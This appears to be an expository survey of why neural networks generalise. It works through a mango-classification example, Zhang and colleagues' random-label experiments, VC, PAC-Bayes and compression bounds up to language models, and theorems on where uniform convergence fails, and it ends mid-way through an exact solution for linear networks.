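# Testing theories of why neural networks generalise, and what one matching quantity would show

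## What a theory of generalisation has to explain

In machine learning, generalisation means predicting well on examples that were not used in training. Neural networks generalise well enough for people to rely on them for translation and image recognition. Researchers still have no agreed way to derive this success from the network, the data and the training method. They have proposed many explanations and offered many kinds of evidence for them. The value of that evidence depends on what exactly needs explaining.

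### A network and its training

A small example from *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) is enough to define the terms. A shopper wants to tell from the outside whether a mango is good. The shopper rates each mango's colour (from 0, dark green, to 1, dark brown) and softness (from 0, rock hard, to 1, mushy). Suppose the shopper buys twenty mangoes, tastes them, and labels the good ones 1 and the rest 0. These twenty labelled examples are the training set.

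A neural network for this task is a function that turns the two numbers into a score. It has a middle layer of units. Each unit multiplies colour and softness by numbers of its own, adds a constant, and passes the result on if it is positive, or zero if it is not. The network then adds up the units' outputs, each with its own multiplier:

score = a₁·max(0, u₁·colour + v₁·softness + b₁) + a₂·max(0, u₂·colour + v₂·softness + b₂) + …

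The adjustable a's, u's, v's and b's are all the network's weights. A network with a hundred units has four hundred weights. Larger networks stack many such layers.

Training means choosing the weights. The training loss is the average error on the twenty mangoes, for instance the average squared difference between score and label. Write it L(θ), where θ stands for all four hundred weights together. Gradient descent starts from random weights and goes downhill: at each step it computes the gradient ∇L(θ), which lists the slope of the loss in every weight, and makes the change

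θ ← θ − η∇L(θ).

The factor η is the learning rate. If the slope in one weight is 3 and η is 0.1, that weight drops by 0.3. Most practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slopes from a small random batch of examples at each step.

The shopper has already eaten the twenty mangoes and now needs good predictions for fresh ones from the same stall. The average error on those fresh mangoes is the test loss, and test loss minus training loss is the generalisation gap. If the loss is 0.01 on the twenty and 0.15 on a few hundred fresh ones, the gap is 0.14. When the answer is a class, researchers often report accuracy, the share of right answers, and the gap is then the drop in accuracy. Mangoes from another country pose a different problem, called distribution shift, which Lyle (2022) distinguishes in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*. The classical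 theorems assume there is no shift.

The Hessian is the matrix of all second derivatives of the training loss, and it gives the curvature in every direction at the current weights. Sharpness is its largest eigenvalue, the curvature in the direction where the loss bends most. At a minimum with sharpness 50, moving the weights by 0.1 in that direction raises the loss by about ½ × 50 × 0.1² = 0.25. With sharpness 2, the rise is about 0.01. Many researchers have tried sharpness as a generalisation measure, a number computed from a trained network and its training data that is supposed to track test performance.

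A network with four hundred weights for twenty mangoes is overparameterised, meaning it can fit the training data in many different ways, most of which would predict badly on new mangoes. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, proved that a network with one middle layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels for n examples with d features each. For twenty mangoes described by colour and softness, 42 weights are therefore enough to reproduce any of the just over a million ways to label them good or bad. The network combines colour and softness into one number, chosen so that no two mangoes tie, which puts the mangoes in order. Each mango has a unit that switches on just before it in that order, so the first mango activates only the first unit, the second mango activates the first two, and so on. One can then set the multipliers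 a₁, a₂, … in turn, each to produce the wanted label.

### The random-label experiment

Even if a network can represent a function that fits random labels, gradient descent might never find it. Zhang and colleagues tested this in an experiment that has framed the subject ever since. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, such as frogs, ships and trucks, with 50,000 training images. They trained several networks on the true labels, then replaced every training label with a random one and trained again with the same networks and optimiser settings. The table gives accuracies in per cent for training without the usual safeguards against overfitting.

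| Network | Weights | True labels, training | True labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |

Zhang and colleagues' networks memorised 50,000 random CIFAR-10 labels almost without error, where guessing would get 10 per cent right. Training took longer only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images of random noise. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in a thousand classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20 per cent training accuracy on random labels. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were randomised, the networks still fitted all the training labels, but test error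 rose steadily towards 90 per cent as the share of random labels grew. The networks evidently learned the remaining signal and memorised the rest.

Explicit regularisation does not account for the 76-point difference in test accuracy between true and random labels. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, and random cropping of the images together raised the small Inception's test accuracy by about three points, from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent. A theory also has to explain the differences between networks trained on true labels, which get less attention. All three networks in the table fit the true training labels perfectly, yet their test accuracies range from 52 to 86 per cent.

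### Why data and training method must enter

The classical explanation of generalisation is based on capacity, roughly the variety of labellings that a network can produce. It relies on generalisation bounds, which are proved upper limits on test loss that hold with a stated probability under stated assumptions. In a classical bound, the gap allowed between training and test loss depends only on capacity and the number of examples.

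Any such bound for the small Inception has to hold for every source of data, including one that assigns labels at random. The gap there is 90 points, so the bound must permit a gap of at least 90 points. It permits the same gap on the true labels, because nothing in the formula refers to the labels. The bound is therefore vacuous, since it guarantees nothing better than a test error of 90 per cent, which guessing achieves. The theorems remain true, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, because they guarantee a small gap if capacity is small, and here it is large.

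Counting only the functions that training can reach still leaves far too many. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) defines this "effective capacity" as the set of functions that a given training procedure can reach on at least one dataset. The set includes the networks that fit random labels, because SGD reached them. Uniform stability, which measures how sensitive a training algorithm is to replacing a single example, fails for a similar reason, since it is a property of the algorithm and does not depend on the labels.

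Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, objects with good reason that none of this is peculiar to neural networks. A polynomial of order 150, with a penalty that grows with the order of each term, fits sensible curves to structured data and can also fit pure noise exactly. A Gaussian process, an older statistical method, reproduces the partly random CIFAR-10 results. Wilson adds that some long-standing bounds do distinguish real labels from random ones, since they depend on how simple the chosen function is rather than on how many functions were available. These examples remove much of the strangeness, but Wilson still concedes that the explanation in each case depends on which function the procedure picked for the data at hand. Wilson also adopts the test that Zhang and colleagues set in a 2021 sequel, which rules out any generalisation measure that gives the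 same result on natural and randomised data.

Experiments show that the data affect what a network learns. Arpit and colleagues trained a network for a single pass over the data from each of 100 random starts. On real data, the network classified some examples correctly almost every time and others wrongly almost every time. On noise, all the examples were about equally hard. Real data contain shared patterns, and networks learn those first. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, compared networks that differed only in their random starting weights, twenty for each kind of data. The twenty trained on true labels largely agreed about new images, so the data had determined most of their predictions. Those trained on the same set of random labels agreed on the training images but contradicted one another on new ones, with growing confidence, because their predictions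 there depended on the starting weights.

The training method also affects generalisation. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, trained a ResNet18 on the true CIFAR-10 labels from two starting points. Starting from random weights, the network reached 84.8 per cent test accuracy. When they first trained it on random labels, it reached 56.0 per cent. Training accuracy was 100 per cent both times. Adding weight decay and data augmentation (randomly cropped and flipped copies of the images) nearly closed the gap, with test accuracies of 94.7 and 94.2 per cent.

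It is less clear how much gradient descent contributes to generalisation, and there may be no single answer. Researchers have compared it with drawing random weights repeatedly until a set fits the training data. Chiang and colleagues reported that this method generalises about as well as gradient descent. Peleg and Hein found that it generalises worse, and attributed the earlier result partly to confounding factors. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved for a simplified class of networks that the method generalises worse as the network gets wider and better as it gets deeper.

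For language models trained on far more text than they can memorise, explaining why the test loss is as low as it is, and how fast it falls with more data, matters more than explaining the gap between training and test loss. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-style networks on random strings and found that they store about 3.6 bits per weight. If that rate holds for a model with 8 billion weights, it can store 3.6 gigabytes. The training text of one recent model of that size takes up about 7 terabytes, far too much for the model to fit well by memorising. On real text, the networks of Morris and colleagues memorised until they reached capacity, then memorised less of any particular text as they began to generalise.

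### Four things called a theory

People use the word "theory" here for at least four different things, and each has to predict something different.

A proved bound is a theorem that limits how large a network's error can be. For the mangoes, it might be that, with 95 per cent probability, the network misjudges at most 30 new mangoes in a hundred. To be useful, the bound must be better than guessing, be calculated from the training data alone, and be higher for coin-toss labels than for real ones. It does not have to be close to the actual error rate, so it is still correct if the network misjudges only 5 in a hundred.

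An exact solution should predict much more, but only for a much simpler network or task, called a solvable model. Without the max(0, ·), for example, the mango network's score is just a linear function of colour and softness, but for suitable data and starting weights we can calculate by hand how the weights change during training. The calculation should reproduce the model's whole training curve. To count as a theory of real networks, it must also identify a quantity that the model shares with real networks and predict its value in the real ones, preferably without fitting any constants.

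Empirical laws are regularities that researchers measure before anyone can derive them. For example, the test loss of large networks falls as a power of the amount of data. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) compare these laws to Kepler's and Boyle's in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, where they argue that such a theory is emerging. Anyone who proposes an empirical law has to make predictions for training runs that were not used to fit it and state its regime, the range of settings in which it should hold, but doesn't have to explain why it holds.

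A proposed mechanism is a causal claim, so it has to predict the effects of interventions. Many researchers credit SGD with a built-in preference for simple functions. If that preference were enough, SGD should reach a simple function even from a bad start. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, plain SGD did not. Relative to the size of the final weights, ResNet18 moved about 0.95 from a random start but only about 0.2 from the bad one, and it settled on a poor solution nearby. The preference is either weaker than claimed or dependent on where training begins.

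Researchers also disagree about what "simple" means. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem ties the simplicity of an individual function to good generalisation, since a function that is short to describe in one language may be long in another. Wilson relies on bounds that use the compressed size of the trained network, under a coding fixed in advance. The two positions are closer than they sound, because fixing the coding in advance builds in an assumption about the world.

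### Measurable, yet hard to calculate

Such questions ought to be easy to settle, since everything about a neural network can be inspected. Simon and colleagues list what defines a training run: the architecture, the data, the loss, and the learning rule with its learning rate and starting weights. The programmer specifies all of these, and anyone can record every weight and gradient at every step of training. In most sciences, researchers have to infer the equations of the systems they study, but the equations for training a neural network are known from the start.

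These equations are hard to solve because they are coupled and nonlinear. In the mango network, the slope of the loss in a₁ depends on u₁, v₁ and b₁, the slope in u₁ depends on a₁, and both depend on the score, to which every other unit contributes. That network has four hundred such equations. The small Inception has 1.6 million, and its Hessian has about 2.7 trillion entries, which change during training. A computer can run the equations forward, which is all that training is, but this doesn't explain the outcome.

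The data are the worse obstacle. Nobody can write down the probability distribution that the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 came from, yet a theory has to account for it. By the no-free-lunch theorem, no learning method generalises on arbitrary data, so the success of networks must depend partly on properties of the photographs. Theorists mostly calculate with artificial data, such as random Gaussian inputs labelled by a simple rule, while practitioners measure generalisation on images and text.

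Even a simple measurement can give opposite results in different studies. Arpit and colleagues found that fully connected networks need more passes over the data to memorise a larger set of noise examples. Attri and Guth found that convolutional networks need fewer. The number of passes needed to reach 95 per cent training accuracy fell roughly as a + b/n for n examples, even when the images were random pixels. When they raised the batch size and learning rate along with n, the advantage for random pixels disappeared on the larger training sets. They do not know what causes the effect.

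## Proved bounds on test error and proofs of their limits

Researchers cannot solve the equations that describe how a large network trains, but they can still prove limits on its test error. These limits, called generalisation bounds, hold for whatever weights training produces, as long as the training examples and the new ones are independent draws from the same source. The simplest bound takes a few lines to derive, and most of the later ones have the same form.

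### Counting bits

If somebody writes down a rule for judging mangoes before buying any, the rule's error on n mangoes is an average over n independent trials, like the share of heads in n coin tosses. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such averages, the probability that the rule's true error exceeds its error on those n mangoes by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²).

A trained network is different, because training chose it to do well on those very examples. With enough candidates, some will have a low training error by luck. Suppose, though, that a file of b bits can describe the network, in a format chosen in advance. There are 2^b possible files, so at most 2^b candidate networks. The probability that any of them has a gap larger than t is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, 2^b · e^(−2nt²). Set this equal to δ and solve for t. With probability at least 1 −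 δ,

test error − training error ≤ √( (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

The inequality covers all the candidates at once, so it covers the one that training picked, whatever the method of picking.

A network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, needs a file of 32 million bits. With 50,000 training images and δ = 0.05, b ln 2 is about 22.2 million, dividing by 2n gives 222, and the square root is about 15. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a permitted gap of 15 is vacuous. If a file of 10,000 bits were enough, the permitted gap would be about 0.26, and a network with no training errors would get at most about 26 per cent of new images wrong. The term ln(1/δ) is only about 3 here, so requiring 95 per cent confidence adds almost nothing to the gap, which depends almost entirely on the size of the file.

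With ten classes, where guessing is wrong 90 per cent of the time, the bound becomes informative below about 117,000 bits, or 15 kilobytes. For the small Inception network of Zhang and colleagues, which has 1.6 million weights, that is 0.07 bits per weight. A network that has memorised random labels almost certainly cannot be compressed that far, because anyone who had the images could read the 50,000 labels off it, and recording 50,000 random choices among ten classes takes about 166,000 bits. The bound is therefore almost certain to be vacuous for memorised random labels but can be informative for real ones, which is the distinction Zhang and colleagues demanded.

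The files may also differ in length. Each candidate network h then gets a share P(h) of the allowed failure probability, where the shares add up to at most 1, and ln(1/P(h)) replaces the term b ln 2. Researchers call P a prior and have to fix it before looking at the training examples. A network with a larger share gets a smaller permitted gap.

### Uniform convergence and VC dimension

Bit counting is a case of uniform convergence, the oldest and most common way to prove generalisation bounds. A uniform convergence proof shows that training error and test error are close for every function in a class at the same time. The uniform convergence bound of a class is the smallest ε such that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, the two errors differ by at most ε for every function in the class.

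In theory weights are real numbers, so the class is infinite and counting files gives no bound. Vapnik and Chervonenkis avoided this problem in 1971 by counting labellings instead of functions. Even an infinite class can produce only finitely many patterns of labels on n given inputs. The VC dimension, written d, is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The rules "good if softer than s", one for each threshold s, have VC dimension 1. A single mango can be labelled either way, but no threshold labels the firmer of two mangoes good and the softer one bad. Once n exceeds d, the number of labellings is at most (en/d)^d, where e ≈ 2.718, so d ln(en/d) replaces b ln 2, apart from constants. The permitted gap is small if n is many times d.

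The VC dimension of a neural network is typically at least as large as its number of weights, which is usually too large for the VC bound to be informative. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) trained networks on 55,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. With that many images, a first layer of only 72 units is enough to make the VC bound vacuous. The best upper limits on the VC dimension of their networks ranged from 26 million to 187 million.

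Many researchers then tried bounds based on the size of the weights instead of their number, since networks whose weights are small, or have moved little in training, can compute a narrower range of functions. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested how two such bounds change with more data. They trained five-layer networks on m MNIST images, one image per step. As m increased, the test error fell as m^−0.43, but the bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68, because the weights moved further from their starting values when there were more images to fit. Improving the constants in the bounds would not change this trend. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

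### PAC-Bayes

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") apply to a cloud of networks instead of a single one. Before seeing the data, one chooses a prior P, now a probability distribution over all possible weights. After training, one chooses a second distribution Q, for example a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. To classify an image, one draws fresh weights from Q and uses that network. Let ê(Q) be the average training error of this randomised network and e(Q) its average test error. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every choice of Q,

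e(Q) ≤ ê(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) ).

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q/P) over weights drawn from Q. It replaces b ln 2 and similarly measures how much information is needed to specify Q to somebody who knows only P. If the training loss stays low in a wide region around the solution, Q can be wide and only the leading digits of each weight matter, so the divergence is small. This is one theoretical reason to expect networks with low sharpness to generalise well.

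Dziugaite and Roy used a somewhat tighter version of the formula to compute numerical bounds. They split the MNIST digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and trained six networks with SGD. Around each solution they placed a Gaussian with a separate width for every weight, and they centred the prior on the random starting weights. They then ran gradient descent again with the bound as the loss, adjusting weights and widths together. The resulting bounds on test error were between 16.1 and 22.3 per cent, compared with an error of 50 per cent for random guessing. In a network with 471,000 weights, the divergence was 5,144 nats, or about 7,400 bits, which is roughly one bit for every 60 weights. On random labels, the divergence rose to 201,131 nats and the bound to 135 per cent.

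These were the first useful bounds for networks with more weights than training examples, but they are loose, since the randomised networks got only 3.2 to 3.5 per cent of test images wrong. The theorem also does not cover the networks that SGD had produced, whose test errors were between 1.3 and 1.8 per cent. Dziugaite and Roy found that the original weights lay well inside the region covered by the noise. This makes it plausible that the two kinds of network generalise for the same reason, but does not prove it.

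### From image classifiers to language models

A compression bound again counts the bits needed to store the model, and it is tighter when the file is smaller. Lotfi, Finzi and others derived such bounds for image classifiers in 2022, and their 2023 paper with colleagues, *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, extended the approach to text. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss on each token is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Guessing uniformly among the roughly 50,000 tokens of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token.

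Hoeffding's inequality requires a loss with an upper limit, but this loss has none because p can be very close to zero. Lotfi and colleagues therefore mixed a small share α of uniform guessing into every prediction. With V tokens to choose from, this keeps p from falling below α/V, and the square root in the bound is multiplied by the resulting range of the loss. Because the tokens in a document depend on one another, the researchers counted whole documents as the independent examples. That made n small, so the file had to be tiny to compensate.

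To achieve this, they trained a restricted GPT-2 small (124 million weights) from scratch. The change to each weight matrix had to be a product of two thin matrices, whose entries were fixed random combinations of a much shorter list of numbers. Only that list, coarsely rounded, has to go into the file, since a random seed reproduces the rest. The bound for this model was 12.12 bits per token, fairly close to its loss of 10.53 bits on held-out text. An ordinary GPT-2 small had a much lower loss, 4.35 bits, but its bound was 70.76 bits. The restricted model typically gave the right token a probability of about 1 in 1,500, compared with 1 in 20 for the ordinary model. The restricted model's text was often ungrammatical.

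Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead of documents as examples. At each position they compare the loss on the token that came next with the expected loss given the preceding text. The difference is zero on average, whatever came before. Sequences of differences with this property, called martingale differences, obey Azuma's inequality, which is similar to Hoeffding's but does not require independence. So n became 9 billion for the OpenWebText collection and 1.2 trillion for a larger one called Amber. With so many examples, the model files could be much larger, and rounding the weights of finished models made them small enough. For Meta's LLaMA2, they rounded each weight to 2 bits.

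| Source | Network | Proved limit | Guessing | What had to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy, 2017 | Six MNIST classifiers, up to 2.4 million weights | 16.1–22.3% error | 50% | Random noise in every weight; weights adjusted to improve the bound; two classes instead of ten |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-2 small | 12.12 bits | 15.62 bits | Training restricted to a short list of numbers; some uniform guessing |
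| Lotfi and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-2 small | 7.61 bits | 15.62 bits | Weights rounded after training; some uniform guessing |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2024 | LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 bits | 14.97 bits | Weights rounded to 2 bits; some uniform guessing |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2024 | LLaMA2-70B | 6.39 bits | 14.97 bits | Weights rounded to 2 bits; some uniform guessing |

The LLaMA2 bounds cover models that write good text, which is a large advance on 2023. Seventy billion weights at 2 bits each take 140 billion bits, so with 1.2 trillion tokens the square root in the formula is about 0.20. For 7 billion weights it is about 0.06. If the loss has a range of 15 bits, the penalty is about 3 bits for the larger model and 1 bit for the smaller. This accounts for most of the difference between the two bounds, even though the larger models had the lower training loss. Amber also contains about 170 tokens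 for every weight of the 7-billion-weight model, whereas the MNIST networks, whose generalisation seemed to need explaining, had fewer examples than weights.

The 2024 bound applies to the expected loss on next tokens redrawn in contexts that occur in the dataset, so it gives no guarantee for new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many continuations are usually possible, so a model cannot do well on redrawn tokens just by repeating the text. They estimated this loss for GPT-2 models of different sizes, using LLaMA2-7B to supply the redrawn tokens, and found a 97.9 per cent correlation with accuracy on other tasks. They also computed the bound for Markov chains, simple models that predict from the last few tokens. The best of these got a bound of 10.5 bits, against 7.6 for GPT-2 small, so the bound reflects more than short-range word statistics.

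### Two bounds from 2026

Proofs that start from the structure of the network have continued alongside those based on file size. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, bound the gap of a fully connected network by a number that they call its Riemannian Dimension. Each trained network has its own value. Suppose that the inputs to some layer, over the whole training set, lie close to a few directions. Changes to that layer's weights in the other directions then barely affect the output, so there is no need to specify the weights precisely there. Leaving out constants, logarithms and some technical conditions, the bound is

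gap ≲ √( (1/n) · Σ (inputs + outputs of the layer) × (effective directions of its inputs) ),

with the sum running over the layers.

Li and Xu measured these directions in networks trained on MNIST. In the widest one, with 4,096 units in most hidden layers, the later layers used only 12 to 22 effective directions. Widening the layers from 64 to 4,096 units raised the number of weights from 6 million to 115 million, while the Riemannian Dimension fell from 64 million to 48 million. The generalisation gap moved between 1.6 and 2.2 percentage points with no clear trend. On CIFAR-10, the Riemannian Dimension fell from 8.8 million for a 20-layer ResNet to 2.6 million for a 110-layer one, and the gap fell from 7.5 to 5.8 points.

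To match the experiments, a complexity measure should go down as networks get larger, and the older measures mostly go up. However, these values are still vacuous as guarantees. Dividing 2.6 million by 50,000 and taking the square root gives about 7, and the smallest MNIST value gives about 28, before any constants. For the 20-layer ResNet, the Riemannian Dimension is over 30 times the number of weights, and the theorem doesn't cover ResNets, only fully connected networks. The bound is also hard to calculate. The version that Li and Xu prove without extra conditions contains averages over the full data distribution, which is unknown. The version that uses only the training set requires new data to occupy nearly the same directions as the training data, and they leave verifying this as an open problem.

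Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, use a different approach for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Their tasks are functions of T bits that add up ω parities, each of which tells whether the number of 1s among D chosen bits is even. They build by hand a transformer that computes the function exactly, and calculate the size of its weights and its sharpness, which they define as the sum of all the Hessian's eigenvalues instead of the largest. They assume that training finds a network with zero training loss whose weight size and sharpness are no greater than those of the hand-built one. This lets them put the hand-built network's values into a PAC-Bayes bound without knowing which network training found. The main sharpness term grows like ωD³.

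The assumption held in their experiments. For D from 1 to 5, trained networks had weights and sharpness roughly a hundred times smaller than the hand-built ones. The gap also grew faster than linearly with D, in line with the bound. But the number of training examples the bound needs again depends on what one counts as proved. For ten parities of two bits each, with T = 20, the bound beats guessing at 8,192 examples if one term is measured on the hand-built network, but needs about 2 billion if that term is proved too. Twenty bits have only about a million possible values, so a training set that large would contain each value about 1,900 times on average.

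Lintilhac and Shaikh also apply the bound to the parity of all T bits. If the model writes out intermediate results, each step is a parity of two bits and the bound on the error grows linearly with T, whereas without intermediate steps the bound grows exponentially. They offer this to explain why step-by-step reasoning helps. It explains why the model succeeds with the steps better than why it fails without them, because a rising upper limit does not prove that the error itself rises.

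### A case where uniform convergence must fail

Nagarajan and Kolter showed that choosing a smaller class of functions cannot always repair uniform convergence bounds. They constructed a task in which uniform convergence gives no useful bound even when the class contains only the functions that the training method produces on typical training sets. Any smaller class would no longer give a valid bound on the gap between training and test error.

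Each input has a few signal coordinates and D noise coordinates, where D is far larger than the number of training examples, m. The label y is +1 or −1. The signal part equals 2yu for a fixed vector u with squared length 1/m, and the noise part is a random Gaussian vector with squared length about 32. A linear classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step, which adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label.

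On a new input, the signal contributes 4y to the score. The noise contributes almost nothing, because independent random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. So the score has the right sign, and the test error is close to zero. On a training input, the weights contain a copy of the input's noise, which adds about 32y to the score. The total is about 36y, which also has the right sign.

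Reversing the sign of every noise vector in the training set, while leaving signals and labels alone, changes the score to 4y − 32y = −28y, so the classifier gets every example wrong. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so this mirrored set was just as likely to be drawn as the original. The definition of uniform convergence allows one to discard a fraction δ of training sets, but one must discard the same sets for every function. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that for δ up to 1/4, whatever one discards, some training set and its mirror image both remain. The classifier trained on that set has a test error near 0 but an error of 1 on the mirrored set. The uniform convergence bound is therefore nearly 1, although the true gap is nearly 0.

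They found the same effect in a trained network. The two classes were points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and the network had one layer of 100,000 units. Test error fell steadily with more training data. Then they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, which gives a dataset with the same distribution as the original. The network misclassified every point in this new dataset, even when trained on 60,000 points. Its boundary between the classes was mostly simple but had small distortions around the training points.

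The theorem applies to two-sided bounds, which limit the gap in both directions and are what all the standard techniques produce. Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds, which look one-sided, fail in the same example. They do not rule out that uniform convergence could work when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay. Their theorem also does not contradict the classical result that uniform convergence is necessary for learning. As *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out, that result concerns whether a problem is learnable at all, while the puzzle about neural networks concerns one algorithm on one distribution.

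The example also suggests why useful bounds have required altered networks. Setting the noise weights to zero leaves a classifier with only a few weights, for which a good bound is easy to prove. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that compressing a real network, or adding noise to its weights, removes a similar component that hardly affects test error but prevents the proof of a good bound. In their linear example, no argument of this kind can extend the good bound to the original classifier.

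### No estimate is accurate for every algorithm and distribution

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) drop the restriction to uniform convergence and consider any formula that estimates test error from the training set and the learned function. For a class with VC dimension d and at most d/2 training examples, they prove that no such formula is accurate to better than about 1/8 for all algorithms and distributions.

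For example, suppose there are d equally likely inputs that the class can label in every possible way, and n of them are in the training set. The true labelling is chosen at random. One algorithm has the true labelling built in and returns it, so its test error is 0. Another algorithm fits the n training labels and fills in the other d − n at random. It gets half of those wrong, so its test error is (d − n)/(2d). In both cases the formula is applied to a function that fits the training set perfectly, and neither the function nor the data shows which algorithm produced it. The formula's best estimate is the midpoint of the two errors, which is off by (d − n)/(4d) either way. With n = d/2, that is 1/8, or 12.5 percentage points. The formula must fail about half the time for one of the two kinds of algorithm.

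A natural response is to let the formula depend on which algorithm was used, since SGD does not have the answers built in. This helps with some algorithms. For example, if an algorithm ignores the data and always returns the same function, its training error is an excellent estimate of its test error. But Gastpar and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the class, it cannot help with algorithms that learn well. Suppose an algorithm succeeds whenever the true function belongs to a favoured family. With few examples, data from outside the family will often look just like data from inside it. The algorithm then returns a member of the family in both cases, but is correct only when the data came from inside the family. Even a complete description of the algorithm is not enough to tell which case has occurred.

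Suppose, for example, that the unknown function is a parity of some of d bits, and that there are fewer than d training examples, so several parities fit the data. Any two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so an algorithm that returns a parity has a test error of either 0 or 1/2. For algorithms that favour a suitable family of parities, every estimate of the test error is off by at least 1/4 in at least 14 per cent of cases. In a version with 11 labels instead of two, the test error is either 0 or 10/11, and every estimate is off by about 0.45 in more than 40 per cent of cases, while a coin toss between the two possible values would be wrong in 50 per cent.

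Both theorems average over distributions that nobody expects to encounter in practice. Unlike real labels, most labellings of d photographs are as arbitrary as the random labels of Zhang and colleagues. Gastpar and colleagues largely accept this, the main objection to the theorems. They recommend that anyone proposing a bound either state the distributions on which it should be tight or make assumptions about the algorithm that rule out learning the problematic families of distributions. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, likewise suggests building assumptions about the data into the bounds, for instance by using unlabelled examples. A compression bound already does something similar, since it is valid for every distribution but tight only where a short file describes a network that fits the data. The negative theorems allow this.

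Another reply is that a bound's tightness matters less than whether it ranks networks correctly. If a bound gives 20 per cent for one network and 40 for another, and the true errors are 2 and 4, the bound is ten times too large but still ranks the better network first. A bound does not necessarily do this, but large comparisons of trained networks can test whether a particular one does. Dziugaite and Roy's bounds ranged from 16 to 22 per cent for networks whose test errors barely differed.

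### Why a valid bound may explain little

The tightest bound comes from a test set. If 10,000 images are set aside and the network is trained on the others, Hoeffding's inequality applies to the finished network, because it was chosen without using those images. With 95 per cent probability, its true error is at most 1.2 percentage points above its error on the 10,000 images. No bound calculated from training data is nearly as tight. But as Gastpar and colleagues say, this bound is a measurement made after training, and it gives hardly any insight into why the network generalises or what would happen if it were changed.

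Nagarajan and Kolter list five conditions a bound would have to meet to count as an explanation of generalisation. It should be small, improve with width and depth where the network does, apply to the unmodified network that SGD produces, get worse as the share of random labels grows, and fall with more data at the same rate as the test error. In 2019 they knew of no bound that met even the first four conditions together. Later results do better on some conditions but worse on others. The 2024 language-model bounds are small and don't change how the model is trained, but they get worse as models grow from 7 to 70 billion weights. The Riemannian Dimension mostly falls as networks grow, but it gives no useful number.

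Even a bound that met all five conditions would not explain why training produced a network with low test error, because its proof takes the trained network as given. A compression bound, for example, explains low test error by showing that the network fits the data and can be compressed into a small file, but it doesn't explain why training finds a compressible network. In their 2023 experiments, Lotfi and colleagues got slightly better bounds for GPT-2 models with 354 to 849 million weights than for the one with 124 million, although they had tuned the small one much more carefully. The larger models were evidently easier to compress, and the researchers write that the mechanism behind this is not clear. Dziugaite and Roy likewise say they could show that SGD had ended up in wide regions of low training error, but not that it had to.

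## Simplified networks whose learning can be calculated exactly

To calculate the network that training will produce, theorists simplify the network or the task until they can solve the equations. Two especially productive simplifications are removing the nonlinear function between the layers, which gives a linear network, and keeping that function but treating the output as linear in the weights, which gives kernel regression.

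### A linear network with two layers

Without the max(0, ·), a network with one hidden layer multiplies its inputs x by a matrix W₁ and the result by a matrix W₂. The single matrix W₂W₁ could compute the same output. Training is still nonlinear because the loss depends on products of weights.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training equations under three assumptions. The inputs are whitened, meaning rescaled and rotated so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The starting weights are small and aligned with the patterns in the data, in a sense explained below. The learning rate is so small that the separate training steps approximate continuous change.

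With whitened inputs, this network can learn only what is in the correlations between inputs and outputs. A singular value decomposition splits these correlations into components, each linking one input pattern to one output pattern with strength s. In data about living things, a strong component might separate plants from animals and a weaker one birds from fish.

For one component, let a be the weight from the input pattern to the hidden layer, and b the weight from there to the output pattern. The network then reproduces the component with strength u = ab. Alignment means that every component has a hidden direction of its own, so the components do not interfere with one another. Each contributes ½(s − ab)² to the training loss. A step of gradient descent changes a by ηb(s − ab) and b by ηa(s − ab). With τ = 1/η and time t counted in steps, the continuous version is

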